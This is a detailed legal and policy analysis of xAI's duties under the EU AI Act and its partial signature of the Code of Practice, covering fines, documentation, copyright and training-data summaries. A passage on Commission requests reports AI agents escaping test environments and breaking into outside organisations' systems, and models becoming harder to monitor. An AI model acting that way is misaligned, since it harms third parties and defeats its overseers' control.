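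The Commission could also argue for the larger figure, because fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and a company could otherwise keep its maximum fine low by putting its AI business in a small subsidiary. If SpaceX itself developed a model or placed it on the market under its own name, SpaceX might be the provider. The implementing regulation does not define turnover, so the question will probably stay open until the Commission fines a subsidiary and the company appeals. The present wording seems to favour using xAI's own turnover, but not strongly.

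The date of a fine also matters, because the calculation uses turnover from the preceding financial year. If that means the year before the decision, a fine imposed in 2026 would use turnover from 2025, before xAI joined SpaceX. The group's turnover would then become a serious issue only for fines imposed from 2027.

### Whether the Code can lower a fine

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The law firm Orrick wrote in *EU Commission* (2025) that adhering to the code could be a mitigating factor.

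Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine. In its guidelines, the Commission says only that it "may" do so, and refers to commitments that the provider has *implemented*. Only the law is binding, so a signatory can insist that the Commission consider its commitments, though it can hardly expect much credit for those it did not keep.

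xAI has commitments on safety and security to point to, and none on copyright or general documentation. Suppose the Commission fined it for lacking a proper copyright policy. xAI could note that Article 101 does not restrict the credit to commitments on the same subject. That would be a weak argument, because good cybersecurity does not make a copyright infringement less serious, and the Commission already treats the benefits of signing chapter by chapter.

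### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some providers did not receive a request because the Commission had already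 been in close dialogue with them.

In a larger batch of requests, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

If a company does not reply to a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying, according to Euractiv. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that a company can be punished for refusing a request even if it turns out to have met all its other duties.

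The Commission then took a harder tone, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the names of two recipients became public. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their AI systems. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent its requests because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's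 *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Speaking in Dublin, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. These subjects closely match the August questions, so some of the requests she meant may be the August ones. Legal experts disagree on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

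The Commission followed up in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The issue also covers an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups and several researchers call on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

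No public source names xAI as a recipient of any of these requests, but that is weak evidence that it received none. The Commission withheld the names in August, and OpenAI and Anthropic became known as recipients only in connection with widely reported incidents. xAI could therefore have been among the companies that received safety questions, or among the more than 30 that received copyright questions.

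### Has signature status affected supervision?

Signing has had no visible effect so far. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three chapters and have faced the most public questioning of any provider, and the AI Office did not accept the documents they volunteered. The incidents are enough to explain this attention, so it doesn't show that signing attracts scrutiny. The questioning is also compatible with the Commission's promise to focus on adherence to the code, because the safety chapter covers incident reporting.

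xAI made the same safety commitments as those two companies, so their experience is a fair guide to what it could expect after a serious incident of its own.

Copyright would be a better test of the partial signature, but there is little evidence. The Commission chose the recipients of its requests based on missing forms and unanswered questions, and Virkkunen did not mention signatures. The requests reached well beyond the signatories. The Commission's September list named 22 companies (21 full signatories and xAI), so at least nine of the more than 30 recipients had signed nothing. The number could be much higher, but nobody has published how many full signatories received requests.

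Signing may still have helped indirectly, because the Commission spared companies already in close dialogue with it. During the first year, it had offered close collaboration "in particular" to providers that adhere to the Code, so a full signatory may have answered the same questions informally. Outsiders do not know which companies the Commission spared, so they cannot tell whether this happened or whether xAI was one of them.

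The AI Office also has few people for this work. The unit that uses the new powers had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It therefore has to choose its cases, and a company that uses its own methods takes longer to assess than one that fills in the standard form. The Office could question xAI more often, as the Commission warned in its guidelines, or put off a slow case while it deals with more urgent ones.

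## Model documentation without the transparency chapter

The two documentation duties in Article 53 overlap. Point (a) requires technical documentation, which xAI hands over only if the authorities ask, and point (b) requires a shorter set for downstream developers. Annexes XI and XII of the Act list the minimum contents of each.

### What the annexes require

Both annexes cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution channels, architecture, number of parameters, input and output types, and licence. They also cover how to integrate the model into other software, the type and origin of the training data, and how that data was curated (cleaned and filtered). The European Commission's *Annex XII* adds details for developers, such as the relevant software versions and the maximum input size.

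The rest of Annex XI is for the authorities only. The provider has to describe how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices. According to Springlex's *Annex 11*, a copy of the legal text, the provider must also record how it obtained and selected its data, how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias, how much computation and time the training took, and how much energy the model consumes. If the energy use is not known, the provider can estimate it from the computing resources used.

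*Annex XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires all this from the provider "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A small developer can therefore be fairly brief, but xAI has much less room for brevity, since its recent models have more than a trillion parameters.

### The chapter's three measures

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) turns these lists into a single commitment with three measures.

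Under Measure 1.1, a signatory records all the information listed in the Model Documentation Form, using either the form or its own format, by the time it places a model on the EU market. It updates the record when the facts change and keeps old versions until ten years after the model's release.

Under Measure 1.2, the signatory publishes contact details for information requests and answers the AI Office by the deadline the Office sets. It gives developers their part of the documentation without being asked. Developers can request more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, and the signatory must reply within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI, a full signatory, takes such requests through a web form linked from its help page *EU AI Act*.

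Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check the records for quality and protect them from unintended changes.

The transparency chapter adds the 14-day deadline and the public contact point, neither of which is in Article 53. Its ten-year rule adds much less, mainly a requirement to keep superseded versions, because xAI's authorised representative in the EU must already keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years.

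### What the form adds to the law

Most fields on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* restate the annexes, with a suggested length or a degree of precision.

| Item | Who sees it | What the form adds to the annexes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The AI Office sees the number; national authorities and developers see a range | Permission to give a range |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | AI Office and national authorities | A suggested length of 600 words in total |
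| Type, origin and curation of data | AI Office, national authorities and developers | A fixed list of origins, such as web crawling and user data |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | AI Office and national authorities | How it got the rights to data from third parties |
| Training compute | The AI Office sees two significant figures; national authorities see the order of magnitude | The precision, and the method of measurement |
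| Energy | AI Office and national authorities | Megawatt-hours for training, and the computation that a sample task takes once the model is in use |

A few fields go further than the annexes. For example, signatories give evidence of the model's authenticity and enter separate dates for its first release anywhere and its release in the EU. The two dates can differ. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, while SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives 14 July as the date it reached the EU market.

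The form is less strict than the law about model size. A signatory can simply tell developers that its model has more than a trillion parameters, whereas Annex XII calls for the "number of parameters". Because xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, it would have to argue for itself that a range is enough.

Under Article 78 of the Act, the authorities must keep what they receive, including trade secrets, confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The form also limits each request to items strictly necessary for the authority's task at the time.

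By not signing the transparency chapter, xAI avoided commitments to meet a deadline, provide a contact point, keep old versions of its documentation and report some figures to a set precision. It still has to record nearly everything else on the form because the AI Act's annexes require it.

### A gap analysis for Grok 4.6

xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, ten days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. (Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September, as reported by Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.) The main public document on the model is SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which runs to 40 pages, most of them benchmark results. Five fields of the form compare with it as follows.

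| Field | What the card contains | What a completed form would add |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | A "1.5T-scale" family, or about 1.5 trillion | Nothing for developers; a figure for this particular model for the AI Office |
| Inputs and outputs | Text and images in, text out | Maximum sizes |
| Training process | The stages and some of the methods | Most of the reasons for the design choices |
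| Origin and curation of data | Broad categories and cutoff dates | How xAI filtered the data for pretraining |
| Compute and energy | No section on either | All the figures |

The missing input limit is a small gap, but it matters in practice because xAI's partners list different figures. Microsoft's *grok-4.6* gives a context window of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* gives 524,288. Both may be right, since each host can set its own limit, but a developer would still want to know the model's own limit.

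The card describes training in more detail than one might expect from a company that complains about disclosure. After pretraining, xAI gave the model extended "supplemental training" on material written by other models and on engineering texts. It then had Grok 4.5 models produce worked examples, used further models to screen out bad ones, and finished with reinforcement learning (training by reward) on coding, office work and computer-aided design. But the card mentions "an improved optimizer and recipe" without describing either, whereas the sample answer on the Commission's form names the optimiser.

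The card divides the pretraining data into publicly available data, data xAI generated internally, and other data it had secured rights to. A footnote adds anonymised records of how people work in Cursor, the coding tool. These categories fit the tick-boxes on the form reasonably well. The separate public summary of training content adds some detail.

Training compute is the largest gap, and outsiders cannot fill it by themselves. xAI trained Grok 4.5, on which Grok 4.6 builds, on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to NeuronFeed's *xAI launches Grok 4.5 with 62% DeepSWE score*, but calculating compute from the chips also requires knowing how long they ran. Compute can also be estimated from the model's size, using a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. With 1.5 trillion parameters and at least 10 trillion tokens, the minimum in xAI's training summary,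 the estimate is at least 9 × 10^25 operations. However, many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If Grok 4.5 used a tenth, the same minimum token count would give 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office needs the actual number, which cannot be calculated from the published figures.

xAI may still have documented these things, since it has no duty to publish compute, energy or training details. It very probably has the compute figure, because it could hardly meet its duty to notify the Commission without tracking compute. It may also give business customers information that is not on the model card. Only the AI Office can find out whether xAI's internal file is complete, by asking xAI.

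The same caution applies to scores for public openness. In December 2025, before the 2026 cards and summaries, the *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI zero for information about how it acquires data. The report is from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that rates AI developers on disclosure. The score covered only what xAI had published, so it did not measure compliance with Article 53(1)(a).

The public material already gives downstream developers most of what they would get from the form, but it is weak on data curation and input limits. xAI also revised the card five days after release and listed the changes, which is roughly the kind of version record that Measure 1.1 requires.

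### Could the open-source exemption help?

Article 53(2) frees providers of open-source models from both documentation duties, under conditions the European Commission set out in its July 2025 guidelines. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not make money from access to it. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

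Grok-1 is xAI's best candidate for the exemption. *Grok goes open source*, on thevergetoday.pages.dev, reports that xAI released the model's weights and architecture in 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify the model freely. The exemption should apply if Grok-1's training used fewer than 10^25 operations and xAI has published enough about the model's capabilities and limitations. It would not save xAI much work, because Grok-1 is several generations old and its documentation would not be due until August 2027.

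Grok 2.5, whose weights xAI released in August 2025, almost certainly does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* describes a custom licence that makes research and non-commercial use free and requires commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines. It also bans everyone from using the model to develop or train other large AI models. The Commission allows licences to require attribution, to require that derivatives be shared on the same terms, and to include proportionate safety restrictions. A ban on training other large models looks more like protection from competitors than any of these.

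Elon Musk confirmed in February 2026 that xAI would open-source Grok 3 as well, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Even a fully compliant licence would not exempt Grok 3, because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk and Grok 3 is very probably one. The exemption assumes that an open release already provides much of the needed transparency, but legislators did not think that was enough for the most capable models. A regulator assessing such a model needs to know how the developer trained and tested it, which cannot be determined from the weights.

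The question is barely relevant to the models xAI currently sells. The Grok 4.6 card lists only xAI's own services and those of its partners as distribution channels, and does not list a download of the weights.

### Do these requirements harm innovation?

If xAI's complaint about innovation was aimed at the transparency chapter, the form does little to support it. The recommended lengths of the form's written answers add up to about 3,000 words, far less than xAI wrote for the Grok 4.6 card. Most of the answers are facts a developer needs for its own purposes, such as what data it used and how long training took.

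The form also would not require xAI to build its models differently. Signatories describe their methods for detecting biased or unsuitable data "if any", so a company with none could say so. If a supplier withholds the information needed to estimate energy use, the company can enter "N/A" and explain what information is missing.

Meeting these requirements would take some work. xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within eleven weeks, and each release would have needed new or updated documentation. Grok is also available through many outside platforms, so the 14-day rule could bring regular questions from developers. This would take up the time of a few employees and might annoy the engineers who have to supply the answers, but it probably wouldn't do serious harm to a company of this size.

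The risk to trade secrets is a better objection. A rival would learn a lot from an honest account of how xAI selects and filters its data and why it trains its models as it does. Confidentiality rules reduce the danger, but officials could still leak the information, and an office that collected it from every leading developer would be an attractive target for hackers. But this is more an argument against Annex XI than against the transparency chapter, because signing it does not change what the AI Office can demand.

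The most awkward item for xAI is data curation, because that information goes to developers as well as officials. Microsoft and Google both offer Grok 4.6 on their cloud platforms, and both make competing models. If they also build Grok into their own products, Annex XII entitles them to some account of how xAI curates its data. The Act lets xAI protect trade secrets when it gives developers information, and the transparency chapter repeats that protection, so a general description should be enough, though xAI might reasonably worry about how general it can be.

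xAI is much less protective of other technical details. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reports that Musk announced Grok 4.7 would have 2.1 trillion parameters. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that in November he described how xAI had replaced the software it uses for reinforcement learning and for running its models. Because Musk posts the size of its models on X, xAI has little basis for objecting to telling a regulator in confidence. Its case for secrecy is strongest for the data, which is also what it is fighting over in California.

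## Copyright policy without the copyright chapter

In its July 2025 post, xAI made only one specific accusation, that of "over-reach" on copyright. The underlying duty comes from Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a copyright policy. Their means of identifying and respecting rights reservations must include "state-of-the-art technologies".

These reservations come from the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns, trends and other information. Under Article 4(3), which W3C (2025) reproduces, the exception no longer applies and a developer needs permission once a rightsholder has expressly reserved the work "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content.

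The most common machine-readable means is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should not fetch.

### Whether the exception covers AI training, and where

The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI came from a court in Budapest. The Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over the use of its news articles in the chatbot Gemini. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits developers to train language models on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

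Advocate General Szpunar's view on training carries limited weight because he advised the judges not to answer the training questions at all. He reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publisher's right covers. Szpunar (2026) also warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that he would sometimes give only a provisional view on such hypothetical matters. The judges do not have to follow him and have not yet ruled. If they agree with him, opt-outs become more important, because a developer would need no permission until a rightsholder objects.

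Geography is a harder problem for the EU because xAI trained Grok 3 in Memphis, and American law may allow copying that the directive does not. Recital 106 of the AI Act, paraphrased in W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, extends the copyright duty to every provider on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Its purpose, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), is to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training in countries with looser rules.

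Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy normally governs the copying. In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, the copyright scholar Quintais argues that recitals explain a law's purpose but cannot create duties. xAI could therefore argue that a policy "to comply with Union law" need not cover copying in Tennessee, because Union law does not apply there. The Commission could answer that Article 53 regulates the sale of models in Europe, whatever law governs the copying. The question will remain unsettled until the Court decides it.

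### Testing the five measures for over-reach

The copyright chapter (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) contains one commitment, divided into five measures. If xAI meant that the chapter goes beyond the Act, readers can check that claim by comparing each measure with the Act and the copyright law the Act refers to.

Measure 1.1 largely restates the Act's existing requirement to have a copyright policy. Signatories describe their policy in a single document and make particular people responsible for it. A company could hardly prove that it had a policy without writing it down. The chapter encourages signatories to publish a summary but does not require it.

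Under Measure 1.2, on lawful access, signatories promise not to get around paywalls and other technical barriers, and to keep their crawlers off websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. Article 53 mentions neither promise, but the mining exception applies only to works that the developer can lawfully access. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar thinks this rules out evading technical protection and collecting from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books and papers). On his reading, the measure demands slightly less than the law. A signatory could break copyright law but still comply with the measure by copying from a new shadow library that no court or authority had yet recognised as a persistent infringer.

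Measure 1.3 puts the Act's rule on reservations into practical terms. Signatories follow robots.txt. They also honour other machine-readable protocols if a standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level. The measure then adds some things that Article 53 does not contain:

- Signatories publish information about their crawlers and how these handle reservations, and let rightsholders sign up for automatic notice of changes.
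- Their crawlers obey every robots.txt instruction, including one that a site's owner wrote only to reduce the load on a server.

Measure 1.4 requires signatories to use proportionate technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training content, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. A company that runs its own chatbot already has to worry about infringing answers. But the measure applies equally when another business builds the model into its product, and Article 53(1)(c) does not clearly make a provider responsible for preventing infringement there. The measure therefore extends the Act's obligations, or at least rests on a broad reading of them.

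Measure 1.5 also goes further than the Act. Signatories name a contact for rightsholders, accept complaints electronically and deal with them within a reasonable time, whereas Article 53 does not require a complaints procedure. Running one costs money, but a company with millions of users already handles many kinds of complaints.

xAI had a point when it called the copyright chapter "clearly over-reach", though "clearly" is too strong. The chapter adds to existing law a complaints procedure, a commitment to publish information about crawlers, and a duty to limit infringement in other companies' products. But its central promises, to respect opt-outs and to copy only from lawful sources, come from existing law and bind xAI whether or not it signs, at least for copying that EU law governs.

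That last qualification may be the most valuable thing xAI kept by not signing the copyright chapter. The chapter's crawling commitments apply to a signatory's crawlers anywhere in the world, so a company that signs largely gives up the territorial argument about Memphis, which xAI can still make. xAI's post does not mention territory, so there is no evidence that this benefit was a motive for the decision.

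### Too much for developers, too little for rightsholders

The drafters struggled to get rightsholders and developers to agree on the copyright chapter, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI Models*. The two sides still disagree about how far the copyright duty should go.

Developers may object to the copyright chapter's legal preamble. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that signatories must "acknowledge" certain statements about EU copyright law and remain responsible for checking that their policy complies with each member state's version of it. One of those statements is that copyright rests on prior consent unless an exception applies. This is standard European law, but a company that defends its training as fair use in American courts may not want to sign a document that says so.

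The chapter also gives signatories little legal protection. Under its first recital, adherence "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law, so a novelist or record label can still sue them.

The technology industry's most detailed objection is to the open-ended part of Measure 1.3. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, on a blog run by the trade association CCIA, accepts robots.txt and opposes nearly everything else. It singles out two protocols:

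- TDMRep, which French publishers developed, lets a website attach a flag and a file of licensing terms. CCIA's writers complain that the flag could contradict the site's robots.txt file, and that no crawler can act on free-form legal terms across the whole web.
- CAWG attaches the reservation to an individual file, such as a photograph. Web platforms routinely strip this hidden data when they compress images, and a signature from a camera does not prove who owns the copyright.

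These technical problems are serious, but the chapter already addresses part of the objection. It covers only protocols that are workable and widely adopted, so one as bad as CCIA describes should not qualify. Robots.txt is also flawed, because a photographer whose picture appears on someone else's site cannot edit that site's file and needs another way to reserve her rights.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that the European system makes economic sense because developers avoid having to license every item and owners can still refuse, provided that reservations are standardised and machine-readable. Biga adds that copyright also protects creators at the output stage, which may be a better point to protect them than training. A developer who accepts this argument has little reason to object to Measure 1.4, and the first half of Measure 1.3 supplies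 much of the standardisation Biga wants.

Publishers have recently criticised a related industry scheme. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared robots.txt entry that lets a site refuse AI training by all participating developers at once (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). An Anthropic engineer wrote the specification. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, called it "window dressing" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). The companies had not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

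The copyright chapter has the same weakness. Measure 1.3 covers crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. The chapter notes only that copyright law still applies to pages that third parties collected independently. A developer could therefore follow robots.txt in its own crawling and still acquire a dataset from someone who ignored it.

Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, objects that the shared entry treats training as allowed unless a publisher opts out. That complaint is about the 2019 directive, which works the same way and which no code of practice could change. The European Parliament has been more receptive, voting in March 2026 to urge new rules that would protect creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright* (2026).

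Rightsholders also doubt that developers respect existing tools. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission from the non-profit behind a family of free licences, complains of "no respect" for robots.txt and proposes an EU registry of opt-outs. Abu-Fadel cites a measurement in which only 0.15 per cent of about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers were for robots.txt files. This is very weak evidence that the crawlers ignore robots.txt, because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages in accordance with it.

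### Which opt-outs count

The EU has no settled list of the signals that count as a reservation of rights, so it is not fully clear what the duty to respect reservations requires. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a fragmented field of opt-out standards that use different vocabularies.

The Commission set out to fix this with a consultation, whose deadline it extended from 9 to 23 January 2026, according to CEPIC's *European Commission launches consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols*. It planned to hold workshops, publish a list of generally agreed protocols and review the list at least every two years. Participants disagreed at the first workshop, in June, and the Commission delayed the second. The list was still unfinished as of early September.

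This process still affects xAI, even though it refused to sign the copyright chapter. The Commission intends its list of opt-out protocols for signatories and "other providers covered by the AI Act", according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. Publishing the list would not make the voluntary code law, but a protocol's inclusion would be good evidence that it is among the "state-of-the-art technologies" that Article 53(1)(c) mentions. xAI may also have lost some influence over the process. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* notes that the Commission invites signatories of the Code to the workshops by default. It is unclear whether that includes a company that signed only the safety and security chapter.

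Szpunar's opinion would extend the duty beyond any short list of opt-out methods. According to Cornelißen, he accepts robots.txt as a valid reservation, along with Google-Extended, the name site owners use in robots.txt to refuse Google's AI uses. He would also accept a reservation in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. That condition becomes easier to meet as language models improve, and an AI developer would have difficulty arguing that its software cannot read a sentence such as "no AI training". If the Court adopts this view, a company that honours only robots.txt could be in breach of the law, whether or not it has signed the copyright chapter.

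The shared robots.txt entry is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardised robots.txt. Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to do so early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. As full signatories, all four are committed under Measure 1.3 to following later versions of robots.txt that the IETF shows to be workable. xAI did not sign the copyright chapter, so it has not made this commitment. If most of its large competitors honour the entry by the middle of 2027, xAI will find it hard to explain to the AI Office why it could not.

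### How xAI's practice compares with the chapter

xAI's main public statement on rights reservations is in the training-content summary for Grok 4.5, published in July 2026. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks whether the provider has signed the Code's commitments on these reservations, and xAI ticked "No". The Commission also asks which opt-out protocols the provider and its data suppliers honour. The company answered that "xAI respects opt-out signals" and gave one example, that it does not train on X data from users who have opted out.

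The example is a poor fit for the question. An X user who opts out may well be reserving rights in her own posts, so the setting has some relevance to copyright. But it works only on X, which xAI owns, and only for people with accounts there. It doesn't help a newspaper that blocks crawlers on its own website, or the photographer if another user who has not opted out posts her picture on X.

The first sentence of the answer is much broader than the example, and xAI may honour robots.txt and several other protocols as well. The answer names none of them, however, although the template asks for them. A gap analysis from xAI's public statements therefore looks like this:

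| Measure | What xAI has stated | Evidence that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Written policy | It respects opt-out signals | The policy itself, with the people responsible for it |
| 1.2 Lawful access | It licenses some text and images, and screens out content that may be illegal | Its crawler's rules on paywalls, and the pirate sites it blocks |
| 1.3 Rights reservations | The same opt-out sentence, with the X example | The protocols it honours, its training crawler's name in robots.txt, crawl logs, and terms with data suppliers |
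| 1.4 Infringing output | Users may not violate copyright | A description of its filters, and tests of how often Grok reproduces protected works |
| 1.5 Contact and complaints | Users can report violations in Grok or by email | A contact and procedure for rightsholders, with records of how it handled complaints |

As with the model documentation, xAI may already hold most of this evidence without having made it public. Neither the Act nor the copyright chapter requires a company to publish its policy, logs or tests.

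xAI's screening relies on keyword rules and automated classifiers, which can catch content that is illegal in itself, such as abuse imagery. They are much less suited to detecting piracy, since a pirated copy of a novel contains the same words as a legitimate one. A list of blocked websites would be better evidence of lawful access.

xAI comes closest to the chapter on the contractual half of Measure 1.4. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which appeared on xAI's website under yet another version of the company's name, forbids users to violate copyright, trademark or other intellectual property law. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses also barred customers from unlawful uses. A ban on users does not supply the technical half, though. Someone might innocently ask Grok for a summary and receive several memorised paragraphs, and only a safeguard in the model or the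 software around it would prevent that.

An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* let people complain through a "Report Issue" button in Grok or a general support address. The button suits a user who sees copied text in an answer, but a publisher with a complaint about crawling may have no reason to use Grok and would have to rely on the support address. That might be enough under the Act, which requires no complaints procedure, so xAI could reasonably leave this gap and explain why.

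### Grok's crawlers

The most practical gap is in information about crawlers. To block one company's crawler in robots.txt, a site owner has to know the name it responds to. The owner can block all crawlers instead, but this also shuts out search engines. xAI's disclosure calls its crawler "xAI Web Crawler", which may be a description rather than the name to use in the file.

Outside trackers disagree about whether xAI documents its crawlers. *Grok Bot User Agent* (2026), from the bot-tracking software company StackFox, lists three crawler names that it says xAI documented, including one for training, and reports that none had ever appeared in StackFox's logs. Centinel Analytica's *xAI-SearchBot* says that xAI publishes no crawler documentation. Known Agents' *What is xAI-SearchBot?* lists a search crawler that it expects to follow robots.txt and does not expect to collect training data.

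StackFox also tested Grok on 6 February 2026 by asking it to read a news site. Within about a second, 30 requests arrived from two data-centre addresses, all labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same kind of test, ChatGPT and Claude identified themselves by name, and Claude read robots.txt first. StackFox says it saw the same pattern from Grok on other sites, and quotes the internet company Cloudflare as finding that Grok "does not self-identify at all".

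This is fairly good evidence of how Grok fetched live pages in early 2026, even allowing for StackFox's commercial interest in bots that are hard to detect, but it is weak evidence about training. Opening a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web to gather data for a future model, and Measure 1.3 covers live fetching only if the company also uses the pages for mining or training.

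Live fetching has its own legal risk, which was the main subject of Szpunar's opinion. In his view, a chatbot's provider may infringe a press publisher's rights if the chatbot gets around an effective technical barrier to reach an article, or if its answer reproduces the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. Posing as Chrome could get a program past a barrier that blocks bots by name, but StackFox did not report that the news site had such a barrier.

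xAI could answer much of this with a single web page that gives the name of each crawler, its purpose and the opt-out protocols it obeys. OpenAI and Google already publish names that site owners can block. The AI Office would need more than such a page, because a published rule does not prove that a crawler followed it. Logs could prove it: for a sample of sites that had reserved their rights, they would show whether xAI's crawler read the reservation and stayed away.

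## xAI's public summaries of training data

xAI can keep its technical documentation and its copyright policy out of public view, but not the training-content summary that Article 53(1)(d) requires. It owes the same summary as Google, which signed all three chapters, and Meta, which signed none, on a template that the European Commission makes mandatory for all of them.

### What the template asks for

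The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. Providers don't have to report material that a model only looks up while answering a question.

In the first part of the form, the provider identifies itself and the model, and picks a size band for each kind of data.

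| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio and video, each | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The second part covers six categories of source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data (made by AI models), and anything else. The Commission varied the level of detail required across them to protect trade secrets. A provider with licensed data need only confirm that it has licences and tick the kinds of data they cover. It has to name other private datasets only if they are publicly known. But it must name every "large" public dataset, defined as one that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public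 data of that kind that the provider used.

The most demanding rule requires the provider to list the top 10 per cent of all the domain names it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. A large company that had scraped a million domains would list 100,000 of them, and could publish the list as a downloadable file.

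Parts of this rule are unclear. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that companies could count the 10 per cent either separately for each kind of content or across all of it, and that the Commission had not explained how to measure size. If a company ranked sites by gigabytes, video platforms would displace newspapers from the list, because text takes up little space. The template asks for a list that is "representative" across kinds of content, which should rule out the most skewed lists.

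The notice also describes the domain list as a summary in "summarised narrative form", and a provider might cite those words to defend a description without domain names. I don't think that defence is strong, because the template calls for them and gives "example.com" as the format.

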